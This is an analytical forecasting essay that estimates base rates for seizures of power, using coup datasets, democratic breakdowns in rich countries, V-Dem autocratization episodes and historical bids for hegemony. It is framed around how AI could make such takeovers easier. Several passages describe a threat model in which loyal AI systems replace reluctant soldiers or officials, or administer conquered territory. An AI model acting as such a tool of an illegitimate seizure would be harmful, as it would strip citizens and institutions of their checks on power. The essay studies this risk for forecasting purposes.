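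Europe is at the other extreme, with only eight successful coups since 1950 in VOA's table. At the all-states rate, it would have had about fifty. The comparison depends on how researchers group countries into regions. Powell and Thyne's 2011 paper lists 72 attempts in the Middle East up to 2010, while VOA lists 44 up to 2023, so the two sources must place some countries in different regions.

### Who leads coups

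*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020. Soldiers led most of them, and civilians led only a few. Senior officers were the largest group, though middle-ranking and junior soldiers led a substantial share.

The all-states class covers some of the people who might seize power with AI much better than others. The record has many precedents for a general who commands automated weapons, but none for the head of an AI company or a president who uses AI to stay in office illegally, because Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes both.

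There are also two possible explanations for why civilians rarely lead coups. They may rarely want to, in which case AI might not change much. Or they may want to as often as officers do but lack troops, in which case AI systems that could do the work of troops would remove the main obstacle. The record of coups can't distinguish between these explanations because it omits civilians who considered a coup but gave up the idea.

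### Using the broad class as a starting point

The best argument for starting with all states is that it leaves forecasters little room to choose cases that suit a conclusion. Political scientists compiled the lists for other purposes, and the class has no boundary that a forecaster could adjust to exclude inconvenient cases. It also has enough events to show how the rate varies over time and between countries, which a class with two or three events can't do. The forecaster still has to choose a list and a period, and those choices alone can move the ten-year figure from about 7% to above 30%, but anyone can repeat the calculation with different choices and compare the results.

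The main objection is that nearly all the events, and most of the country-years, come from states very unlike those where companies build frontier AI. Powell told VOA that coups are increasingly limited to the poorest countries. Six of the seven African countries with successful coups between 2020 and 2023 had economies smaller than $22 billion in 2022, compared with $25 trillion for the United States. This exaggerates the contrast because total output partly reflects population, but the countries also differ in their institutions and in whether their armies are fighting a war at home. A 19% chance of a coup in the next decade is too low for Burkina Faso and far too high for Canada.

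Defenders of the broad class reply that forecasters should start from the average of 2% a year and then adjust for what they know about the country. The starting point matters less when the evidence about the country is stronger.

Under the formula from Davidson's work on timelines, a long record without coups brings different starting estimates closer together. Suppose a forecaster starts at the all-states rate of 1 in 50 a year, gives it the weight of one imaginary success, and then learns that countries like the one in question have gone 2,000 country-years without a coup. Treating those years as independent lowers the estimate to 1 in 2,050 a year, or about 0.5% over ten years. The earlier forecaster, who started at 1 in 1,000, ended up at 1 in 3,000 with the same record, or about 0.3% over ten years. The gap between the two estimates shrinks from a factor of twenty to a factor of about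 1.5.

But consecutive years in the same stable country are far from independent. If the 2,000 quiet years carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the forecaster who started from all states estimates a risk of 1 in 150 a year, or 6.5% over ten years, and the other estimates 1 in 1,100 a year, or 0.9% over ten years. In that case, most of their original disagreement remains. How much the all-states rate should influence a forecast for a rich democracy therefore depends on how many independent tests of its stability the quiet years contain.

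## Coups in rich democracies

Most of the coups behind the all-states average happened in poor countries. Restricting the class to rich democracies lowers the ten-year estimate from about 19% to 1% or less, but it leaves so few coups that a decision about one country can triple the result.

### Income and the risk of a coup

*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) compared 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the wealthiest. It also found that a coup made further coups more likely, even when the analysis allowed for the possibility that coups and low income cause each other.

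Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, studied how long democracies survive at different income levels. They classified 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships each year from about 1950 to 1990, and measured income per person in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. A democracy with an income under $1,000 had a 12.5% chance of falling in any given year, which implies an expected life of eight years. The risk fell steadily as income rose. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, whose income was $6,055 in 1975, the year before soldiers overthrew its government. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that income, and none fell, even in recessions.

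Their tentative explanation is that a dictatorship is less worth fighting for in a rich country. Rival groups can accept election results, which give each of them some share of national income, or fight for a dictatorship in which the winner takes everything. Extra income matters less to people who already have a lot, and a rich economy takes longer to recover from the damage caused by fighting. The argument assumes that taking power requires a destructive fight, so a group that could use AI to take over a government without one would have less reason to hold back.

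Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, write a plotter's expected payoff as:

*E* = *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *B* the payoff from success and *C* the payoff from failure, which is usually negative. In Przeworski and Limongi's explanation, wealth mainly lowers *B*. AI could raise *p*, so a country could become both richer and more exposed to coups.

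Later studies mostly confirm that income and stability go together, but differ on why. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) separated coups from cases in which elected leaders ended democracy themselves. In two of its three datasets, democracies with twice the income had a 42% to 47% lower coup hazard. The estimate from the third was similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Gassebner and colleagues ran over three million regressions to test 66 proposed causes of coups, and singled out slow growth, previous coups and other political violence. Rich democracies have usually had few coups and little political violence, so part of the apparent effect of income may be due to their peaceful past.

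Argentina also strongly affects the income findings. Przeworski and Limongi's data include nine falls of democracies with incomes above $3,000, four of them in Argentina. Without Argentina, the richest democracy to fall would have been Uruguay in 1973, at $4,034. *Level of Development and Democracy* found that between 1945 and 1996 income predicted democracy much less well in Latin America than elsewhere. When Treisman dropped Argentina and Uruguay from the main regression of another study of the region, income did appear to protect democracies. Dropping rich democracies that fell will always make the reference class look safer, which is a reason for forecasters not to exclude Argentina as an oddity.

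### Where to draw the income line

Przeworski and Limongi published their counts by income, so we can see how the estimate changes with the income threshold. Their data cover every kind of democratic breakdown, so the hazards below are somewhat too high for coups alone. The last row uses the Jeffreys estimate because no democracy in that group fell.

| Income above (1985 dollars) | Democracies that fell | Country-years | Hazard per year | Over ten years |
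|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 39 | 1,611 | 2.4% | 22% |
| $2,000 | 16 | 1,294 | 1.2% | 12% |
| $3,000 | 9 | 1,110 | 0.81% | 7.8% |
| $4,000 | 4 | 960 | 0.42% | 4.1% |
| $5,000 | 2 | 853 | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| $6,000 | 1 | 740 | 0.14% | 1.3% |
| $7,000 | 0 | 619 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Raising the threshold from $3,000 to $4,000 removes the coups in Greece in 1967, Chile in 1973, Suriname in 1980 and Fiji in 1987, along with one of Argentina's. Chile falls short of $4,000 by $43 and Suriname by $77. A threshold of $3,900 would restore both coups and raise the hazard by about half. No theory of coups favours one of these thresholds over the other.

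Uruguay's place is also doubtful, because its elected president dissolved parliament in 1973 with the army's backing. Most definitions would class this as a self-coup, though Treisman classes it as a military coup.

Another problem with the famous $6,055 threshold is that it is the income of the richest democracy that fell, so the same data could not contain any falls above it. A forecaster who had chosen $6,000 beforehand would have counted one fall in 740 years, or 1.3% over ten years. At $6,055 the count is zero in 736 years, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.7% over ten years and a rule-of-three ceiling of 4%.

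A fixed income threshold also treats the democracies that collapsed between the world wars as poor. Przeworski and Limongi guess that incomes were about $1,800 in Italy in 1922 and $1,500 in Germany in 1933. Yet Germany was one of the most industrialised countries of its time, and would count as a rich democracy by the standards of its day. *Why Democracies Survive* warns against relying on Italy and Germany because they were highly exceptional. But any collapse of a leading democracy will be exceptional, so this is a weak reason to exclude the two cases from a forecast of rare events.

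### The count since 1990

Argentina is no longer the richest democracy to have fallen. The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* puts its income before the 1976 coup at roughly $13,600 in more recent prices, and lists four richer democracies that have fallen this century. Only Thailand's fell to a coup, in 2014. In the other three, elected leaders concentrated power in their own hands. The Wilson Center dates these breakdowns to 2004 in Russia, 2008 in Venezuela and 2016 in Turkey.

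Thailand may not belong on that list. Good Authority's *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* compared countries by wealth per person excluding oil and found that, among the recent democratic breakdowns listed by the political scientist Larry Diamond, only Turkey had reached Argentina's level. Diamond's list included Thailand. The choice of income data therefore determines whether the class contains one successful coup or none.

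Extending the count to 2025 takes some guesswork. Roughly forty democracies a year have been richer than Argentina was in 1975, which adds about 1,400 country-years to the original 736.

A stricter class could include only democracies with incomes above about $26,000 in 2011 prices. That is the highest income at which Treisman found that any democracy had failed, excluding foreign occupations, and it comes from Hungary in 2018, where the government weakened democracy from within. Democracies have spent very roughly 1,000 country-years above that income without a successful coup.

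| Class, 1951 to 2025 | Successful coups | Country-years | Jeffreys estimate over ten years | 95% upper limit over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer than Argentina in 1975, with Thailand | 1 | 2,100 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Richer than Argentina in 1975, without Thailand | 0 | 2,100 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Above $26,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 3.0% |

Thailand's one coup triples the estimate for the wider class. The estimate for the richest democracies is also higher than the estimate for the wider class without Thailand. The richest democracies are not thought to be more fragile, but they have fewer coup-free years on record. Past a certain point, narrowing the class therefore raises the estimate instead of lowering it.

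A statistical model can use more information than a single threshold. Treisman estimated the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States from its income, growth, years as a democracy and several other characteristics. He put the annual risk of any kind of breakdown at 0.04% using Polity, a dataset that scores countries' political institutions, and at 0.07% using the V-Dem democracy data. The annual risk was 0.6% for losing Freedom House's "free" rating and 0.00002% for no longer meeting the Lexical Index's electoral standard. If these annual risks stayed constant, the risks over ten years would be 0.4%, 0.7%, 5.8% and 0.0002%, respectively.

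The largest of the four figures is about 30,000 times the smallest. The definitions explain part of the gap, since a country can lose its "free" rating and still hold competitive elections. But the smallest figure also relies on extrapolating far beyond any democracy that has failed, and Treisman advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously. He is more confident that the United States is far from the conditions in which democracies have broken down. In the Polity data, the breakdown with the lowest estimated hazard was in Greece in 1949, at 0.21%, about five times the American figure for 2018. The US economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the country to face the risk that Chile faced in 1972. The published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), also concludes that an American breakdown is extremely unlikely. The model can simulate a depression,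 but it has no variable for how many people a coup requires.

### South Korea in 2024 and the US Capitol in 2021

Democracies with incomes above $26,000 seem to have had no conventional coup attempts. Two recent events in such countries might count as attempts, depending on the definition.

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. Under the constitution, a majority of the assembly can require the president to lift martial law. Legislators climbed over fences to get in while staff barricaded the doors against soldiers. Within about three hours, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn.

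The assembly impeached Yoon that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The court attributed the assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, so they would not count this as a coup attempt, but it counts as a failed attempt under the standard question. It is the more informative of the two cases for a forecast about AI, because reluctant soldiers helped defeat it, and automated forces trained to obey the president might not have hesitated.

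On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol and interrupted Congress as it certified Joe Biden's election victory. Congress finished the count that night. The Cline Center counts the attack as a coup attempt, while Powell and Thyne leave it out. Their codebook excludes protests without support inside the state, events not meant to overthrow the chief executive, and self-coups. A crowd trying to keep the sitting president in office could fall under more than one of these exclusions.

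Researchers also disagree about whether the United States was still in the class by then. Polity's coders stopped classing it as a democracy in 2020, but Treisman rejects that decision as inconsistent with Polity's own criteria and past practice. If Polity was right, a democracy with an income of about $55,000 per person has already broken down, more than twice the income of any other democracy that has done so.

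Counting either event as an attempt raises the attempt rate but not the number of successful coups. The last column below uses an assumed success rate of one half, which is the rate in the record for all states.

| Events counted as attempts | Attempts in 1,000 country-years | Successes | Chance of an attempt over ten years | Chance of a successful coup if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | None | None observed | No estimate |
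| One | 1 | 0 of 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Both | 2 | 0 of 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The 50% success rate is probably too high for rich democracies. Among democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975, the best-known failures are Spain in 1981, when armed Civil Guards held parliament overnight, and Turkey in 2016. Venezuela, which was close to the income line, had two failed attempts in 1992 and another in 2002 that removed Hugo Chávez for only two days. Including Thailand's successful coup, one of six attempts succeeded, or 17%. Adding the failed attempts in South Korea and the United States lowers the rate to 12.5%.

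If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at most one success 11% of the time, but eight would do so only 3.5% of the time. Counting the two disputed events therefore raises the expected number of attempts against rich democracies, but also strengthens the evidence that such attempts usually fail.

### How far to rely on the class

Of the reference classes with a usable record, rich democracies most closely resemble the Western countries where companies build frontier AI. They have similar incomes, competitive elections, independent courts and professional armies under civilian control. A forecaster who thinks a coup in those countries would need the same human support as past coups did has good reason to start with a probability of about 0.5% over ten years and little reason to go above 3%.

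Even that range may be too narrow, because the sample is small and not random. The 1,000 country-years above $26,000 come from around 35 countries, many of them allies. If those countries are independent, counting them instead of years hardly changes the estimate. If they provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the Jeffreys estimate rises to about 1.6% over ten years and the upper limit to about 10%. Selection also makes the record look safer, since a country has to avoid serious upheaval long enough to become rich, and leaves the class if its democracy falls. Stability could also cause wealth, though Londregan and Poole found little evidence that coups affect later growth. A common cause is harder to dismiss, because *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* compares each country with its own past and finds that the link between income and the survival of democracy disappears.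 If the same history made some countries both rich and stable, a newly rich country may be less safe than its income suggests.

South Korea had military coups in 1961 and 1979, and it had been a democracy for only about 36 years when Yoon declared martial law. Treisman found that no democracy had failed after more than 52 years, except through foreign occupation. A reference class of rich democracies at least that old would exclude South Korea, Spain in 1981 and Thailand, but include the United States. It would fit the United States better, but the attack on the Capitol might be the only possible coup attempt in it.

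## Elected leaders who dismantle checks

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for sixteen years, and for the last eight, V-Dem, a project that measures democracy, classed the country as an autocracy. Powell and Thyne's coup data exclude him because he was the sitting executive. His government is a standard example of executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader gradually weakens the checks on his own power, often through formally legal means.

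*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes how the usual ways of undermining a democracy have changed since the Cold War. Open coups, self-coups and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer, while executive aggrandizement and subtler manipulation of elections have become more common. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* (Cleary and Öztürk) gives the example of a self-coup by Alberto Fujimori, who as president of Peru closed congress in 1992 with the army's support. Researchers can date that event, but they often can't date aggrandizement, because it consists of many small steps, such as a new law on appointing judges or the sale of a television station to a government ally.

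If Bermeo is right, the coup rate has fallen since the Cold War partly because people who try to seize power have switched to other methods. A forecaster who counts only coups would mistake that switch for a fall in the overall risk.

### How scores become episodes

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate matters such as press censorship and the fairness of elections. It combines their ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, uses V-Dem's index of electoral democracy to identify autocratization episodes, which are continuous periods of substantial decline.

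An episode starts in a year when the index falls by at least 0.01, if the total fall eventually reaches 0.10. It continues until the index goes five years without another fall, rises by 0.03 or more in a single year, or rises by 0.10 over five years. Its recorded end date is the last year in which the index fell by at least 0.01.

Under these rules, a democracy that loses 0.02 a year has had an episode if the decline lasts five years, but not if it recovers after four. The threshold excludes random variation in the ratings, but researchers may recognise an episode only years after it began. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), identified an episode in Croatia for the first time and dated its start to 2012. Counts for the most recent years are therefore likely to rise.

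Episodes also happen in countries that are already autocracies. In a democracy, an episode ends in breakdown if the country falls below V-Dem's minimum standard for a democracy and then meets one of three conditions: it stops holding multiparty elections, holds an election as an autocracy, or stays below the standard for five years. A democracy survives if it returns to the standard before meeting any of these conditions, or if its score settles at a lower level that still meets the standard.

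In Hungary, the last year before the decline was 2009. Orbán and his party, Fidesz, took office in 2010 and gradually removed checks on the executive, restricted the press and interfered in elections. The annual falls totalled more than 0.10, so the episode qualifies. It had met none of the stopping rules by 2025, when Hungary had lost 0.45 on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which also covers courts, civil liberties and the legislature. Nord and colleagues list no larger fall among the episodes then under way.

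V-Dem has classed Hungary since 2018 as an electoral autocracy, a state whose multiparty elections are not free and fair enough for a democracy. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021), whose data end in 2019, already counts Hungary as a breakdown. In April 2026, Orbán conceded electoral defeat after the opposition party Tisza won 138 of the 199 seats in parliament (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026, *Hungary election*). A large enough rise in Hungary's score would end the episode, but the breakdown would still be recorded.

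### The chance of a start and the chance of breakdown

Boese and colleagues treat the survival of a democracy as a process with two stages. A democracy may avoid an episode altogether, or it may enter one and still avoid breakdown. Between 1900 and 2019, democracies spent 4,374 country-years outside any episode, and 96 episodes began. Of the 84 that had finished, 65 ended in breakdown. Multiplying the two rates gives the annual hazard of starting an episode that ends in breakdown:

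*h* = (96 / 4,374) × (65 / 84) = 1.7%

| Period | Episodes starting per year at risk | Finished episodes that ended in breakdown | Hazard per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1992 | 1.7% | 78% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 1993 to 2019 | 2.7% | 77% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 1900 to 2019 | 2.2% | 77% | 1.7% | 16% |

The choice of unit affects how much worse the period since the Cold War looks. The number of new episodes of decline worldwide rose more than fivefold, from 0.4 a year to more than two. But there were also many more democracies that could decline, so the rate per democracy rose by only about 60%. Once an episode had begun, the chance of breakdown hardly changed.

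Twelve episodes were still unfinished in 2019, so the 77% breakdown rate excludes them. The rate would be 68% if all twelve democracies survived and 80% if none did.

The ten-year figures are too high for a country that is stable today, because decline takes time. The average finished episode lasted 4.7 years, counting only the years before any breakdown. If all episodes that end in breakdown took that long, only those that began in roughly the first five years would reach it within ten, and the 16% would fall to about 9%. For a democracy already in an episode, the relevant figure is 77%.

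These rates also include more than executive aggrandizement. An autocratization episode can have any cause, and the breakdowns include coups such as the one in Mali in 2012. A forecaster who adds this hazard to the coup hazard will therefore count some events twice. In Peru's current episode, some researchers blame the legislature rather than the president. Peru has had seven presidents since 2021, and voters directly elected only one of them.

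### Rich democracies

Boese and colleagues test whether income matters at each stage, though they don't give a separate rate for rich democracies. They found that richer democracies were less likely to enter an episode, but no more likely to survive one. I would put little weight on the second result. The estimated effect of income on survival is close to zero, but the margin of error includes an effect about as large as the one on entry.

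There is better evidence that democracies survive more often when courts can constrain the executive and when the country has long experience of democracy. Old, rich democracies usually have both advantages, so a 77% breakdown rate is probably too high for them. Among the better-off countries, democracy survived two episodes in South Korea (one from 2008 to 2016 and another that ended in 2023), one in Poland that began in 2015, and one in the United States that began in 2016. It broke down in Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela. That is three breakdowns in seven episodes, but the list is hand-picked and far too short to give a reliable percentage.

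The risk of entering an episode may no longer be low in these countries. V-Dem's researchers count five episodes that began in Western Europe and North America in the past ten years: two in the United States and one each in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The region has about two dozen countries, so the rate is roughly 2% a year, close to the world average. If 77% of episodes were fatal, each country would have about a 15% chance of a fatal episode starting within ten years. But none of the five has ended in breakdown so far. Nord and colleagues attribute the British decline largely to weaker freedom of expression and media freedom, which is much less serious than a seizure of power.

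Counting breakdowns directly avoids borrowing the 77%. The previous section used democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975. Elected leaders have ended democracy in four of them: Russia, Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary. The Wilson Center listed the first three. All four cases came after 1990, and the class accumulated about 1,400 country-years in that period.

| Breakdowns counted | Country-years | Hazard per year | Over ten years |
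|---|---|---|---|
| All four, since 1990 | 1,400 | 0.29% | 2.8% |
| All four, since 1951 | 2,100 | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| Turkey and Hungary only, since 1990 | 1,400 | 0.14% | 1.4% |

The last row leaves out Russia and Venezuela because much of their income came from oil. The same class has had at most one successful coup since 1990, in Thailand. Elected leaders have therefore ended democracy in rich countries two to four times as often as soldiers have, so a forecaster who looks only at coups misses most of the recorded cases.

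### Have the experts become harsher?

The episodes depend on expert ratings, and political scientists disagree about whether the experts' standards have stayed the same. Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared the ratings with indicators that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the past decade. Leaders may now use methods too subtle for simple indicators to detect, or experts may have become more pessimistic and give lower scores for the same behaviour. Little and Meng considered the change in experts the simpler explanation.

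Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem replied that the simple indicators cover too little of what makes a country democratic. A government can win a competitive election after years of pressure on judges and broadcasters, and a count of election results won't show that pressure. The researchers argued that compiling "objective" indicators also requires judgement, and that there is little evidence of a general shift in how V-Dem's experts rate countries.

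Orbán's party lost Hungary's 2026 election by a landslide, so it clearly faced real competition, even though V-Dem had classed the country as an autocracy for eight years. Similarly, V-Dem reclassified Mauritius as an autocracy in 2023, and voters replaced its government in 2024. But an opposition can win an unfair election if it is popular enough, so Orbán's defeat doesn't show that Hungary's earlier elections were fair.

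The dispute over expert pessimism only modestly changes the rate for all democracies. If pessimism explained the whole increase in episodes since 1993, a forecaster could use the pre-1993 rate, which would lower the ten-year figure from 19% to 13%. The count for rich democracies depends even less on small changes in scores, since few researchers would call Russia or Venezuela a democracy today. Expert pessimism matters most for countries that have declined recently but are still democracies, which now include the United States.

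### The United States in 2025

Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Forty-four countries were in autocratization episodes, down from a peak of 50 in 2021. The average level of liberal democracy has fallen from its peak by 10% with all countries weighted equally, by 30% weighted by population, and by 36% weighted by economic output. The last two figures are larger because liberal democracy has declined in big countries such as India and the United States. These averages do not give the hazard for any single country.

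Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their episodes began, and democracy had already broken down in 15 of them, or 54%. This share can't replace the 77% because eight of the 13 surviving democracies had only recently joined the list, and their episodes may continue for years. Democracies that recover also leave the list, while countries that keep declining after a breakdown stay on it.

The United States' score for liberal democracy fell by 24% in one year, to 0.57, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Nord and colleagues describe a rapid concentration of power in the presidency under Donald Trump. Their measure of the legislature's ability to constrain the executive fell by a third, to its lowest level in over a century. They find only six larger one-year falls in any country since 2000, five accompanying military coups and one accompanying a self-coup in Tunisia.

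The United States is no longer classed as a liberal democracy but is still classed as an electoral one. Its electoral scores have held steady, but this is weak reassurance. Experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores reflect the 2024 election.

Steven Levitsky, a political scientist at Harvard, goes further and calls the American regime a type of authoritarianism. Little and Meng's argument is a reason to be more cautious, because a change in experts' mood could have the most effect in a case like this one, a sharp one-year fall in a country whose politics experts everywhere follow closely. Treisman's objection to Polity's 2020 downgrade is a precedent for such doubts, though the changes in 2025 may be much larger than those he was judging.

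Which reference class the United States belongs in depends on whether V-Dem's experts are right about one year. If it is a rich democracy outside any episode, the direct count gives a risk of about 3% or less over ten years. If it is a democracy in an episode, the worldwide record gives a risk of 77%, and a forecaster then has to decide how much its courts and long democratic history reduce that risk.

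### When a breakdown counts as a seizure

The standard question is about unconstitutional control that lasts at least seven days, and many democratic breakdowns don't clearly meet that test. In Hungary, Orbán's party won enough seats in 2010 to rewrite the constitution by itself, so it is hard to name a day on which he illegally took control, even if the country was no longer a democracy by the end.

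V-Dem's data give a rough idea of how often leaders openly disregard the constitution. Its experts rate whether members of the executive respect the constitution, and that rating fell substantially in at most 18 of the 44 autocratizing countries. The limit is 18 because the rating is not among the twenty that fell in the most countries, and the twentieth fell in 18. Some leaders may have broken the law without a large fall in the rating, but many episodes seem to consist mainly of pressure on the media, civil society and elections.

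For rich democracies, the estimate can depend more on whether elected leaders who dismantle checks count as seizing power than on which years are included. If all four breakdowns since 1990 count as seizures, the ten-year probability is 2.8%. If none does, it is 0.4%, using the Jeffreys estimate for 1,400 country-years without an event. The forecaster has to examine each case and decide whether any step broke the constitution.

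Self-coups are easier to classify. President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament in 2021 and then ruled by decree. He later held elections that most parties boycotted. His takeover would count under the standard question even if he had lost power a month later.

The 52 self-coups that Powell and Thyne removed from their list give a rough estimate of how common such takeovers are. Over the 9,300 country-years from 1950 to 2010, they amount to about 0.56% a year, or 5.5% over ten years for an average state. This is roughly a quarter of the rate of successful coups in the same period. The 52 may include failed attempts and self-coups in dictatorships, which would make the rate too high for successful self-coups in democracies. But the original lists were mainly of ordinary coups, so they probably missed some self-coups. South Korea's self-coup in 2024 failed, so it would count only as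 an attempt.

The episode data can also miss a seizure. Suppose a president closes parliament in March and backs down in June. That seizure lasts long enough to count under the standard question, but V-Dem would record no breakdown if the country returned to democracy before meeting any of V-Dem's three conditions for one. An AI-enabled seizure that failed after a few months could go unrecorded for the same reason.

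Reversals matter more for estimating whether control would last. Boese and colleagues stop following a democracy once it breaks down, so their 77% doesn't measure how many countries later recover. Nord and Lindberg (2025) find that recovery after a decline is the most common form of democratic resilience, and that resistance seems most effective within four to six years of the start of the decline. Nord and colleagues list ten countries where democratization closely followed a decline. Five, including Brazil and Poland, reversed the decline before democracy broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia restored democracy after it broke down, though Zambia has since fallen back below the threshold for democracy.

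Some of these recoveries depended on the leader's mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that did not. In its case studies, the leaders who failed had made serious policy blunders and miscalculations, while those who succeeded had largely avoided or limited such errors. Past reversals may therefore overstate the chance of recovery under a leader who gets much better advice.

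This class fits the many AI scenarios in which the person taking power is already a head of government. It fits less well on speed, because Orbán faced voters several times while consolidating power and his opponents had sixteen years to organise. A leader who replaced reluctant officials with loyal AI systems might act before the next election. For a rich democracy outside an episode, the class supports a starting estimate of 0.4% to 3% over ten years, but it can't show how much that kind of speed would raise the estimate.

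## Bids for hegemony and conquests by small expeditions

Coups and executive aggrandizement both happen inside one state. Two other reference classes cover attempts to control other societies, and they seem to support opposite forecasts. Every great power that tried to dominate modern Europe failed, whereas a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires within about fifteen years. A forecaster asking whether a long lead in AI would let a group dominate its rivals could therefore start near 0% or near 100%. Both figures are success rates per attempt, so answering the standard question also requires an estimate of how often people try.

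### Europe's failed bids

The usual list of European bids for hegemony has six entries. The Habsburg emperor Charles V and his son Philip II of Spain made the first two in the sixteenth century. France made the next two, under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany made one in each world war. Every bid led to a war among most of the great powers, and outsiders often helped decide the outcome. The Ottoman Empire fought Charles V, Britain opposed the French, and the United States joined both wars against Germany.

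Balance-of-power theory holds that when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others form alliances against it, build up their own forces and copy whatever made it strong. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known advocate, thought this happened in every system of states. If he was right, a country with a large lead in AI should expect a coalition against it.

Six cases can't establish a low success rate very firmly. With no successes in six attempts, the Jeffreys estimate is 7% and the 95% upper limit is 39%.

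Even the count of zero successes depends on how much control counts as hegemony. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), a collection of great-power rivalries, describes Charles V's wars with France as ending in a century of Habsburg supremacy. A forecaster who counted Charles and Philip as successes would get a rate of two in six, or 33%. Most lists count them as failures because neither ruler subdued France and Europe remained divided among rival states.

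### Hegemony outside Europe

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so Europe's record can't show that the theory holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines other periods and regions. The full case studies are in a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), which counts a system as mainly hierarchical if one state gains political and military domination over most of it. The book reports that its cases ended in hegemony "over and over again".

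Their eight studies cover seven systems, since two of them deal with Rome. In outline, the history of each system is as follows:

| System | What happened |
|---|---|
| Middle East, 900 to 600 BCE | Assyria conquered most of the region |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BCE | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean, from about 200 BCE | Rome defeated its rivals and eventually ruled the whole coast |
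| India, about 600 to 232 BCE | The kingdom of Magadha grew into the Maurya empire, which held most of the subcontinent |
| China, to 221 BCE | Qin conquered all the other states |
| The Americas, from 1400 | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions until the Spanish arrived |
| East Asia, 1300 to 1900 | China headed a hierarchy that included Korea and Vietnam |

By a rough count, one state came to dominate the others in six of the seven systems (86%). This figure isn't directly comparable with Europe's zero in six, which counts bids rather than systems. China, for example, counts as one success in one system but one success in three bids, because Wei and Qi failed before Qin succeeded. Wei dominated its neighbours in the fourth century BCE until Qi defeated it, and a coalition then crushed Qi in 284 BCE.

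Nobody in this debate has published a full list of failed bids for the seven systems. If each of the six successes followed two failures, as in China, the rates would be:

| Record | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe since 1500, by bid | 0 | 6 | 0% observed, 7% with Jeffreys |
| Europe, if Charles V and Philip II succeeded | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| The seven other systems, by system | 6 | 7 | 86% |
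| The seven other systems, by bid | 6 | 19 | 32% |
| Europe and the others together, by bid | 6 | 25 | 24% |

Most of the contrast between Europe and the rest of the world disappears once both are measured in the same unit. Suppose every bid anywhere has a 24% chance of success. Six bids in a row would then fail about 19% of the time, so Europe could have been lucky. At least one of six bids would succeed the other 81% of the time, and one success is enough to end the balance, which would also explain why so many systems ended up with a dominant state.

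According to a reader's summary of *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman et al., 2008), balancing played a role only about half of the time. This doesn't mean that half of bids for hegemony succeeded, since rivals sometimes unite and still lose, and some bids fail without much opposition.

The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009). In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he concluded that the evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory. It might be consistent with a weak version, in which states try to balance but their efforts don't necessarily produce a balanced system.

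Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons why balancing might fail. Stopping a rising power benefits all its rivals, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to someone else. They may disagree about which state is the real threat, and the rising power can offer some of them a share of the gains. Copying its methods often requires reforms that powerful people at home resist. Rulers with better administrative techniques can also hold larger empires together.

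A government with a long lead in AI might have an advantage on several of these points. Its rivals might not know how large the lead was until it was too late to catch up, and AI systems could administer conquered territory without a large civil service. But several of today's rivals have nuclear weapons, and no ancient empire had to conquer a state that could destroy its cities. The ancient cases show that coalitions often fail, but they are less useful for estimating how often coalitions would fail now.

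### Why Allison's count measures something else

The political scientist Graham Allison's project at the Belfer Center identified sixteen rivalries over the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them, or 75%, ended in war. This well-known figure is the share of rivalries that led to war, but people can easily mistake it for a success rate.

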